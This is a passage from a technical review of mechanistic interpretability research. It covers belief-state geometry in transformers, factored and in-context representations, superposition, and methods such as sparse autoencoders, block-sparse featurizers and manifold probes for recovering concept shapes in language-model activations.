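A second process in the 2024 paper separates belief states from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether the first two differ. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. The trained transformer still represented these states differently. The distances between its representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. Shai and colleagues explain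 that two histories with the same next-token prediction can still differ in what they predict for later tokens. A model that discarded the difference would make worse predictions a few tokens later.

In this second model, the geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers into one long list, so a study that examined one layer at a time would have missed it.

The theory of optimal prediction determines which histories a predictor must distinguish, but it does not imply that the belief states must be linearly readable. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The linear representation in trained models is therefore an empirical finding that a theory would still have to explain. The 2024 experiments involved no interventions, so they did not show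 whether the models use the geometry or how they update the belief states.

### Several hidden processes at once

Ordinary text presumably depends on many hidden variables, such as the topic, the speaker's mood and the grammar of the current sentence. Tracking every combination of their values quickly requires many dimensions. Two processes with three states each have nine joint states, so a joint belief state needs eight dimensions. If the processes are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of the individual probabilities, so two separate belief states with two dimensions each contain the same information. For N such processes, a joint belief state needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while separate belief states need only 2N in total.

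Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a joint or a factored representation. They ran five independent processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and gave every combination of outputs its own token, for a total of 432. Nothing in a token revealed that it had five parts. A joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Models with up to 480 numbers per activation gave similar results, which suggests that the main model didn't learn a factored representation just because it had only 120.

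The model also represented the five processes in nearly separate regions of activation space. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the dimensions used by each added up to 14, while all five together used 12. If the regions had been perfectly perpendicular, the two numbers would have been equal. In another experiment, the researchers linked the processes in a chain, so that each depended on the outputs of those above it, and the model still factored them.

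The more surprising result came from data that do not factor exactly, which the researchers made by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer then cannot know whether a given token is informative about all five processes or about none, so its beliefs about them become correlated, and keeping a separate belief state for each process loses some information. At every noise level, the transformers first compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With more noise, they later used more dimensions and their predictions improved. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards factoring. The evidence clearly shows that training reaches the factored solution first. It is less clear that the models are biased towards it, because simple solutions often come first in training and the models did leave this one when the data were noisy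 enough. Simple recurrent networks, an older architecture, also learned factored representations, although the result was less clean in larger networks.

If the same holds for language models, it would explain why an activation might be a sum of many small flat regions, as Engels and colleagues proposed. Each region would hold the belief state of one hidden process.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extend this to processes that react to each other, like two people in conversation. They prove that if the beliefs about two such agents start out uncorrelated, they stay separable however long the agents interact. A small transformer trained on the joint sequence held both belief states in linearly readable form, with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation that represented one agent with the same part from a different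 sequence, the model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the new belief would predict. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses these beliefs than a linear map alone, although the method did not work for every process they tried.

Two of their other results limit what factoring can reveal. First, they prove that any joint sequence can be described as two agents in feedback. Finding separate parts in a model therefore shows only that the world it learned about can be described as having those parts, not that it has them. Second, merging several tokens into one, which gives the model a coarser sequence, can destroy the factoring and force the model to use more dimensions. This matters for models that read text because any text is a coarse record of whatever produced it.

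### Curves of belief in a language model

The models discussed so far learned from data that researchers designed. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, instead studies an existing language model, Llama 3.2 1B, for which the researchers designed only the prompts. Each prompt was a list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a chosen mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve, so it had inferred the mean and standard deviation from the prompt.

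The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100, and the activations traced a smooth curve. When they instead varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean at 500, the activations traced a second curve roughly perpendicular to the first. Linear probes identified which of nine means a prompt had with 87% accuracy in the first layer, rising to 99% in the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction represented the mean over its whole range.

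After 1,000 numbers, the mean of the distribution changed from 300 to 700, and the model's predictions quickly moved to the new mean. Their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. With repeated switches, the model adapted faster each time.

This behaviour does not match the ideal observer that Sarfati and colleagues used for comparison, which assumes that all the numbers come from one fixed normal distribution. Even after 300 numbers from the new distribution, that observer would expect a mean of only about 392, because the first 1,000 numbers still count. The mismatch may reflect this assumption rather than a fault in the model, since an observer who thought the distribution might change would also adapt quickly. Researchers can derive the correct belief state for a model trained on a process they designed, but for an existing language model it also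 depends on what training has led the model to expect, which they do not know. Sarfati and colleagues measured the curve and did not derive it in advance.

Sarfati and colleagues also steered the model by moving last-layer activations from prompts with a mean of 300 towards those for 700. Moving them along a straight line made the output much too widely spread by the time its mean reached 500, whereas moving them along the fitted curve kept the standard deviation close to 100 as the mean changed. Steering with the probes' directions also preserved the spread if the steering followed the directions as they gradually changed, but only between about 300 and 500. Since the last layer feeds directly into the output, these tests provide little evidence about how earlier layers use the curve.

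The activations also were not a sum of one part for the mean and one for the spread. If they had been, the two curves would have been enough to predict the activations for every other combination of mean and spread, but these predictions did not match the actual activations. Representations may therefore not be factored everywhere. This does not contradict the theory behind factored representations, because that theory concerns separate hidden processes, and the mean and the spread are two properties of one distribution.

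In May 2026, an independent researcher repeated the study and confirmed most of it: the two curves, the response to the switch, the contrast between straight and curved steering, and the failure of the additive prediction. Sarfati and colleagues had also reported that a probe for an intermediate mean could be estimated accurately from its neighbours, but the researcher found a substantially weaker match, even with Goodfire's released code. In the original study, the number of dimensions that the probes occupy rises through the layers and drops at the last one. The drop disappeared when the researcher fitted the probes with a different optimisation method, so it is at least partly a result of the fitting. The steering result, which matters most for Goodfire's programme, held up, but the reproduction used the same model and task, so it does not show how widely the result applies.

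### Geometry that forms inside the prompt

The number lists put a value on a curve, but numbers already had an order before the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for in-context learning of representations), asked whether a prompt can give words an arrangement that has nothing to do with their meanings. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a square grid and took a random walk, writing down each word they reached. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only this list to continue, and any word next to the current one on the grid counted as correct.

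For each word, the researchers averaged the activations over the most recent 50 tokens. As the prompt grew longer, the averages in a late layer rearranged until their first two principal components showed the grid. When the prompt instead contained neighbouring pairs of words from a ring, the averages formed a ring. There, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

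To measure this without relying on plots, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A(i, j) · ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

where h(i) is the average activation for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if two words are neighbours and 0 if not. Low energy means that neighbours are close together. For example, put four words at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the sides are the links of a four-word ring, the energy is 4, counting each link once. If two adjacent words swap places, two of the links become diagonals and the energy rises to 6. In Llama, the energy fell as the prompt grew, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy rose steeply. Simply remembering which words had already appeared could not explain the accuracy curve.

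Park and colleagues also prove that if a minimal-energy arrangement does not collapse, its first two principal components are the graph's spectral embedding. For a ring, these are one sine wave and one cosine wave, the same pair that arranges the months in a circle. The two circles may have a similar origin, because a random walk puts words that are neighbours on the graph next to each other in the prompt. This gives the prompt its own co-occurrence statistics, which the model could be picking up as it reads.

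They suggest that the model runs something like an energy minimisation internally. Falling energy is consistent with that, but also with much simpler mechanisms. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. In a blog post, Arditi identified attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that perform induction, meaning they find earlier occurrences of the current word and use what came next. He argued that these heads explain the sudden improvement by accumulating local transitions, so the model need not infer the grid as a whole. Another blogger, Ransome, replicated the findings and tried other graphs. If Arditi is right, the grid in the plot would be real, but it could be a by-product of many local lookups rather than a map that the model uses.

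A related question is whether the model can use the arrangement for other tasks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) inserted an instruction between the random walk and the point where the model had to apply what it had learned. The models struggled to do so, which is easier to understand if the grid exists mainly to continue the walk. The paper also found that, for some models and graphs, the arrangement forms early in the prompt and then degrades.

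Whatever the mechanism, the statistics of the training text cannot determine the grid, because the grid did not exist until somebody wrote the prompt. A theory therefore has to take the prompt as an input instead of assigning each word a fixed shape. It also has to predict how much context the model needs to form a new arrangement, which layers the arrangement appears in, and what happens to the old one.

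Park and colleagues report an example of the last problem. They gave the model a ring of weekdays in a scrambled order. The familiar weekday circle stayed in the first two principal components, while the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context the model followed the scrambled order, so the largest shape in the plot did not match its behaviour.

### From small synthetic processes to large models

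The original belief-state experiments used three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Balcells and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether the original results carry over. They gave six existing language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes, written as letters such as "F Q V F Q". The team designed 30 of the processes for the study, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Each sequence was 20,000 tokens long, and the models' predictions settled after the first 5,000 to 10,000.

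After that, linear probes could recover the belief states from the activations. At the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process, while probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs scored extremely low. Interventions supported the result, since replacing or moving the belief part of an activation in line with the theory left the predictions about as good as before, while substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse.

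This is good evidence that belief-state geometry also occurs outside toy models, but the researchers selected processes that the models could predict well, so the results describe successful cases. The smallest model gave weaker results. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as a method that uses only the last three to five tokens. Such a method never calculates a full belief state, although its predictions can be close to those made from one. Balcells and colleagues found that the activations often contained better information than the model used in its output, which would explain how belief states can be so easy to read in a model whose predictions are less than ideal.

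*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) studied the problem with a small model and text closer to natural language than strings of three letters. Google's Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden state, which usually stayed the same and occasionally moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

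The new model's activations predicted the ideal observer's belief state with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current state, and only a small part from learning which states follow which.

Jerpelea also examined how the eight states themselves are arranged. A belief state is a point that moves as evidence arrives, whereas the month circle is an arrangement of the values a variable can take, and the belief-state experiments had not shown that one leads to the other. The average activations for the eight states initially formed a ring, but this was misleading because activations just after a switch still carry traces of the previous state. That state is always a neighbour, so the traces alone pull the averages of neighbouring states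 together. When he used only the part of each document before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the first two principal components.

A weaker ring remained elsewhere, where a circular pattern in the correct order explained 38% of the variance between the states. None of the other 2,519 possible orders did better. The margin is modest, because for any eight points the average over all orders is 2/7, or about 29%. In the control models, the correct order did not stand out. The same check would be useful for the word grids, but it is hard to apply because the previous word in a random walk is always a neighbour of the current one.

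This experiment comes close to the decisive test that the co-occurrence account had lacked, but it does not distinguish that account from the prediction-based one. Neighbouring states on the ring occur near each other in the text, so both accounts predict a ring.

Scale is the largest remaining obstacle. As Shai and colleagues noted in 2024, a complete belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than an activation has, so a large model must compress it. Factoring is one way to do that, and in 2026 they called it plausible that larger models factor too. But the theory does not yet specify which distinctions a model should drop when even a factored version does not fit, so it cannot yet predict the exact shape of a model's representations of ordinary text.

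## How many concepts share one activation space, and how their shapes are recovered

Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, a layer could represent at most 4,096 concepts, and fewer if some of them lie on curves that take up several dimensions. Text involves far more concepts than that. Most interpretability researchers think models exceed this limit through superposition, which makes concepts interfere with one another. Superposition may help cause the concepts' shapes, and it also hides them, because each activation is a sum of contributions from many concepts. A plot of the months reveals their shape only because the researcher already knows to vary the month and average out everything else.

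### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to store three features, A, B and C, each either absent (0) or present (1). Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature, the next layer takes the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction, then applies a ReLU, a standard neural network operation that replaces negative values with zero.

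| Present | Activation | Inner products with A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each feature interferes with the other two by adding −0.5 to their readings. When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes this interference completely. When two are present, both of their readings are half as large as they should be, and when all three are present, the activation is the same as when there are none. The scheme therefore needs features that are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, about 95% of the inputs that contain any feature contain only one, compared with 43% if each occurs in half of the inputs.

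*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied small networks that compress and reconstruct features of this kind. When the features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, the networks arranged them in regular shapes. The paper compares this to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere.

This account does not explain why January would be next to February. If all features are independent and have the same statistics, swapping the directions for February and August makes no difference to how well the network does, so training does not favor calendar order. Training does penalize any two features whose directions are similar. If the inner product of January and February were +0.5, a text that mentioned only January would produce a reading of 0.5 for February, and the ReLU would not remove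 it.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition in real networks to be less uniform. They found that correlated features sometimes merged into one and wrote that they were far from having a comprehensive theory of such cases.

### When interference helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* replaces the independent features with words from Wikipedia. The researchers divided the text into passages of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 frequent words appeared in each as a list of zeros and ones. They trained a small network to compress each list into far fewer numbers and reconstruct it. The true features are known in this set-up, which is never the case for a language model.

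If word i has the direction wᵢ, and fᵢ is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, the network's reading for the word is

ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where the sum runs over all other words and bᵢ is a constant that the network learns. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. In the triangle, interference only does harm. When words are correlated, it can carry information.

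Suppose a linear network has to compress twelve equally common month words into two dimensions, and the correlation between two months depends only on the interval between them and falls smoothly as it grows. The best arrangement places the months evenly around a circle, each as a vector with squared length 1/6, so two months separated by an angle θ have the inner product (1/6) cos θ. Ignoring the constant term, a passage that mentions only January produces a reading of 0.17 for January. If the passage also mentions December and February, the reading rises to 0.46. If it mentions only January and July, the two cancel and the reading is zero. Neighbouring months count as evidence for January, which is reasonable in text where they tend to appear together.

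The circle also needs smaller weights. Its twelve squared lengths add up to 2, compared with 12 for twelve separate directions of length one. Many networks, including language models, are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours the circle.

The researchers first tested the idea on twelve artificial features with circular correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear network did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so that the ReLU could remove the interference. With twelve, it no longer formed a circle and gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

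The Wikipedia network behaved similarly. When it compressed passages to 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle, and a linear decoder without a ReLU recovered them with an R² of 0.98. "Christmas" pointed roughly the same way as "December", so a mention of December raised the reading for Christmas. If a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancelled. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. It did much better on real passages, and interference improved the reading in 81% of those that contained the word.

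This account has the same starting point as the derivation of the month circle from co-occurrence statistics, but it adds the effect of crowding. As the number of dimensions in the network increased, the months stopped forming a circle, while the Roman numerals from I to X stayed in order. For a fixed set of features, a wider layer should therefore have weaker circles. This is hard to test cleanly in language models because wider models usually learn more features too.

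The older picture still applies to most words. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, while recovering another 4,073 required the ReLU. The networks have only one compression step and use the same weights to compress and reconstruct, so they show possible effects of crowding but don't establish its effects inside a language model.

Crowding doesn't explain every shape, either. The same researchers trained a network to say in which direction one US city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, yet the network learned a map. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The intact network was 98% accurate. Its accuracy was 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions and 22% when they removed only those directions. The map exists because the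 task needs coordinates. A plot alone would not show whether a map arose for this reason or because nearby cities often appear in the same texts.

None of this gives a total for how many concepts fit. For curves, that depends on how many dimensions each one takes up. The curve for the twelve months can occupy eleven dimensions with all its ripples, whereas a flat circle needs only two. When these numbers add up to more than the layer's dimensions, the concepts can't all be perpendicular, but the layer can still store more of them in overlapping regions if few are present at the same time. If each concept takes three dimensions, at most 1,365 can be present together in 4,096 dimensions without overlapping, though the total stored can be larger. Manifold capacity, as used in neuroscience, measures how many categories a flat boundary can separate, not how many concepts fit.

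### What a sparse autoencoder does to a circle

The standard tool for taking superposition apart is the sparse autoencoder. It has a dictionary of directions D₁, D₂, …, usually several times as many as the layer has dimensions. For each activation x it computes a strength zᵢ for every direction, using a linear map and a ReLU, so no strength is negative. It then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

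Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · R(z)

where R(z) is small when few directions fire, meaning that few have a strength above zero, and λ sets how much this matters. A common variant, called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Researchers find out what a direction stands for afterwards, by examining the inputs on which it fires.

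The three directions from the triangle, 120 degrees apart, can also describe a circle around the origin, since every point on it is a sum of at most two of them with no negative strengths. An SAE that has learned these directions may therefore have found three separate features or the coordinates of a single circle. The firing patterns differ between the two cases. Three sparse, independent features seldom fire together, whereas a point on the circle makes two directions fire unless it lies exactly on one of them.

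Training also encourages the SAE to use more than three directions. To rebuild a point on a circle of radius one that lies halfway between two directions separated by an angle α, the two strengths must add up to 1/cos(α/2). With three directions the sum is 2, with twelve it is 1.04 and with 24 it is 1.01. A penalty on the sum of the strengths therefore favours many closely spaced directions, each covering a small part of the circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a circle and found that the SAEs could slightly reduce their loss by "tiling" the circle with more directions that each fired less often.

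This makes it harder to interpret how SAEs improve with size. A larger dictionary may lower the loss just by representing the months more finely, without finding any new concepts. In the worst case, most of the added directions would go to a few common curves, and rare concepts would never get one. For a circle, the gain from adding directions soon becomes small, as the drop from 1.04 to 1.01 shows. Surfaces could take up many more directions, because twelve positions along each of two dimensions already make 144. How much this matters in a language model depends on how large these gains are on real activations, which we can't learn from a toy circle.

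### Shattering, compact capture and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the problem on both synthetic data and a language model. They assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few curves or surfaces, one for each concept present. (They admit that calling these "manifolds" is partly convention and "partly hope".) An SAE can then cover a curve in three ways:

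- **Shattering:** Different directions fire on different parts of the curve, with almost no overlap. For the months, there might be one direction for each.
- **Compact capture:** A small, fixed group of directions fires along the whole curve, and their strengths work as coordinates.
- **Dilution:** Many directions fire on overlapping parts of the curve, and no small group accounts for all of it.

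Compact capture is the most useful for interpretation, because one group of directions corresponds to one concept. Bhalla and colleagues prove that it can occur if the SAE reconstructs the curve well and its directions are close enough to perpendicular. For a curve that spans k dimensions, the cosine between any two directions must stay below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a flat circle (k = 2). The proof assumes an idealised way of choosing the strengths, which a trained SAE only approximates.

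The synthetic data contained 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. The team trained TopK SAEs with 512 directions and varied k, the number allowed to fire at once. To measure how well an SAE captured a shape, they checked how accurately it could reconstruct the shape using only as many directions as the dimensions the shape spans. The SAEs did best near k = 4, while lower values shattered the shapes and higher values diluted them. For a real model, the best k is unknown and may differ between concepts.

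For the test on a real model, the team trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. Concepts such as days, years, colours and temperature showed dilution, because the reconstruction kept improving as directions were added well beyond the number of dimensions each shape spans. On the curve of years, some directions fired once every ten years, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. In the temperature example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a direction labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve and one about extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are correct, but a reader couldn't tell from either that the two directions belong to one scale.

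Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains two well-known complaints about SAEs. Two training runs can learn different directions because there are many equally good ways to tile a curve, and steering with one direction can fail because it pushes the activation off the curve. Both explanations are plausible, but SAEs also have faults unrelated to curves.

### Putting the pieces back together

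If a concept's directions are scattered through the dictionary, researchers can try to group them after training. Bhalla and colleagues built a pipeline for this that needs no labels:

1. Run the SAE on many activations and record only whether each direction i fired (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1).
2. Fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to these records. It gives each pattern of firing a probability proportional to exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ).
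3. Group the directions that have strong couplings Jᵢⱼ, whether positive or negative.
4. For each group, project the activations onto the space that its directions span, and plot the principal components to see the shape.

In the second step, hᵢ accounts for how often a direction fires overall, so a direction that fires on almost everything is not linked to everything. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the dependence that remains between two directions after the model has accounted for all the others. Directions that share a curve have positive couplings under compact capture, because they fire together, and negative couplings under shattering, because when one fires, the others do not. The third step therefore accepts couplings of either sign.

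Engels and colleagues found their weekday and month circles by grouping SAE directions that point in similar ways. This method can miss a curve, because the directions that span it may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on only nine directions, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often directions fire together gave the clearest groups, while the angle between directions did not recover the groups.

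The full pipeline recovered the shapes for temperature, colours and political bias in Llama 3.1 8B. This was a success, since the team already knew those shapes from labelled data. The pipeline also found a previously undescribed shape for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, but this one is a hypothesis because there is nothing yet to check it against. The team calls this kind of grouping a workaround until better tools exist, because directions that respond to several concepts blur the statistics it relies on.

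### Learning whole blocks

A more direct solution is to make the basic unit larger. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, introduces block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions each. For each activation, the main versions keep the k blocks with the largest overall strength and set the rest to zero. The strengths within a kept block can take any values, including negative ones. A block's overall strength indicates whether its concept is present, and the individual strengths indicate where on the concept's curve or surface the activation lies.

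The team tested this on synthetic sums of lines and curved shapes. They matched each shape to a single block, or to a single direction in the case of an SAE, and measured how much of the shape's variance it reconstructed. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test independently, with 64 lines and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions and four of them present at a time. Both sets of results are R² values:

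| Method | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| SAE with directions grouped after training | not tested | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | not tested |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.77 |

An alternative, the mixture of factor analysers, treats each activation as a point from one local cloud, so it cannot represent a sum of several shapes. Comparing a whole block with one SAE direction is somewhat unfair to the SAE, so the second row groups SAE directions. Grouping closes more than half of the gap when concepts occur independently. When Jerpelea and Ananthram made some concepts tend to occur together, the grouped SAE scores fell to between 0.41 and 0.59, while the block-sparse featurizer stayed at 0.77. Concepts in real text are correlated, so this result is a better argument for blocks than the headline comparison.

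Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that blocks have a problem similar to the SAE's. Some shapes split across two blocks, and which ones split depended on the random starting point of training. Every shape fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs. Matching the number of blocks to the number of shapes did not help, and allowing eight blocks to fire instead of four caused every shape to split. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

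Real activations have no known answer, so Fel and colleagues used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a chosen accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label covers several directions. In a dictionary of twelve directions, there are 924 ways to choose six that fire, so specifying the choice takes 9.9 bits. If the same directions are grouped into four blocks of three, there are only six ways to choose two blocks, which takes 2.6 bits. But larger blocks also add bits, because the message must include more strengths for each block. On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block, and blocks always gave shorter descriptions than single directions.

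They also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many each block used. The average was near three, but blocks may use more dimensions than that, because the figure is a stable rank. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so it gives little weight to small components. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, they found a block that represents the orientation of curved lines. Its first three waves, which complete one, two and three cycles per full turn, account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If each wave divides its variance equally between a sine and a cosine, the block has a stable rank of about 3.4, although these three waves alone take up six dimensions.

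The InceptionV1 block is still the best evidence that blocks find something SAEs miss. Earlier work had described separate neurons and SAE directions that each respond to curves at certain orientations. This single block covered all orientations. It also explained why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees, since a wave with two cycles per full rotation has the same value at both orientations.

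Almost all of this evidence comes from vision models. Fel and colleagues suspect that assuming blocks would be wrong for language, just as assuming single directions is wrong for curves. Language may need units that reflect hierarchy or order in time.

### Starting from a known concept

When researchers already know which concept they want, they can use labels. *Supervised multidimensional scaling*, which Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed, compares several candidate shapes for one concept. The researcher writes down the distance d that each shape would put between any two values. If dates are fractions of a year and δ is the difference between two of them, the distance is δ for a line and

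2 sin( π · min(δ, 1 − δ) )

for a circle. December and January are 11/12 apart on the line but only 0.52 apart on the circle, where January and July are 2 apart. For each candidate, the method learns a linear map W from activations to three dimensions that makes the distances match as closely as possible. It then computes the stress on held-out activations,

S = Σ ( ‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

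and the shape with the lowest stress wins.

Tiblias and colleagues compared how well seven shapes, including lines, circles, semicircles, logarithmic lines and unordered clusters, fit dates, durations, times of day and historical events. The best-fitting shapes were mostly intuitive, such as a circle for calendar dates. The stress values were often close together, so they called a shape preferred only if it had the best average score and differed significantly from every alternative in repeated tests.

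The linear map is a weak point in this kind of test. Twelve month vectors can easily be linearly independent in a space with thousands of dimensions, and if they are, some linear map sends them to any twelve positions. It could arrange the months in a circle or in alphabetical order even if the activations had no such order. Testing on held-out activations reveals this only if they include months that the map was not fitted on. Using three dimensions also puts the cluster hypothesis at a disadvantage, because at most four points can then be equally far apart. Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions, which makes this second problem less worrying.

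Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, does not choose a shape in advance. His Manifold Probe looks for functions of the concept's value that a linear probe can predict from the activations. An ordinary probe for the year tries to predict the year itself. The Manifold Probe finds the function f₁ that activations predict best, then the next best function f₂ that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression finds the direction uₖ along which each function appears in the activations. The estimated curve is

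φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + u₃f₃(z) + …

If the months lay on a flat circle, the first two functions would be a sine and a cosine. The method penalises the functions' curvature to keep them from fitting noise, and sets the strength of the penalty from the data.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. The probe found several functions of time and location that could be predicted well from held-out activations, some of them better than the date or coordinates themselves. After he rotated the functions to make them easier to interpret, the decades and many of the states were approximately separable.

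The method assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. A song's release date is not independent of its musical style, because a disco song is probably from the 1970s. Part of the curve for time could therefore represent musical style, and the probe can't separate the two.

### A common test

These methods return different kinds of object, which makes them hard to compare. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares them by their effect on a model's text. The benchmark uses each method to recover the region of activation space for a concept such as animals or weekdays, draws random points from it, and mixes each point into the model's activations while the model answers an unrelated question. Another language model grades the answers. Each answer should mention the concept, read fluently and address the question, and together the answers should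 cover many different animals or days. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

The benchmark covers ten methods, six concepts and four models. Only weekdays and years have an order, which curve fitting needs, and the main comparison of curves uses weekdays alone:

| Method, tested on weekdays | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
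| Single direction (difference of averages) | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| SAE directions | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Flat region around the concept's average (five methods) | 1.76 to 1.84 | 1.75 to 1.81 | 1.70 to 1.72 |
| Curve fitted through the days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

The curve has the best score on one model, but on Llama all five flat regions beat it. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that curves are competitive where they apply. More consistently, both curves and flat regions do much better than single directions.

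Much of this advantage may come from where the flat regions are centred rather than from their shape. They are centred on the average activation for the concept, and when the team centred them on the origin instead, the scores fell for every model. As a control, the team also drew points at random in all directions around the average, ignoring the recovered directions. On Gemma 3 1B, this control scored 1.39 averaged over the concepts, compared with 1.54 to 1.59 for the flat regions and 0.99 for SAE directions. On the other three models the control did substantially worse, so the recovered directions matter there. The benchmark centres the SAE regions on the origin, so their low scores may be due more to that centring than to bad directions.

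The test used only five questions. A high score shows that a region contains useful points, but it doesn't show that the region has the right shape. For example, a flat disc that contains the weekday circle could score well even though the points inside the circle don't correspond to any day.

### Finding the shape one assumes

Fel and colleagues describe every tool of this kind as a hypothesis about how activations arise. An SAE, for example, returns directions even when the data lie on a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram found the opposite error in block-sparse featurizers, where a single three-dimensional block sometimes contained up to three unrelated linear features. On real activations, such a block could be mistaken for a newly discovered surface. Supervised scaling can only select from the shapes on its list, and the Manifold Probe is biased toward smooth functions. A fitted curve goes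 through its points regardless of what lies between them, which is itself disputed.

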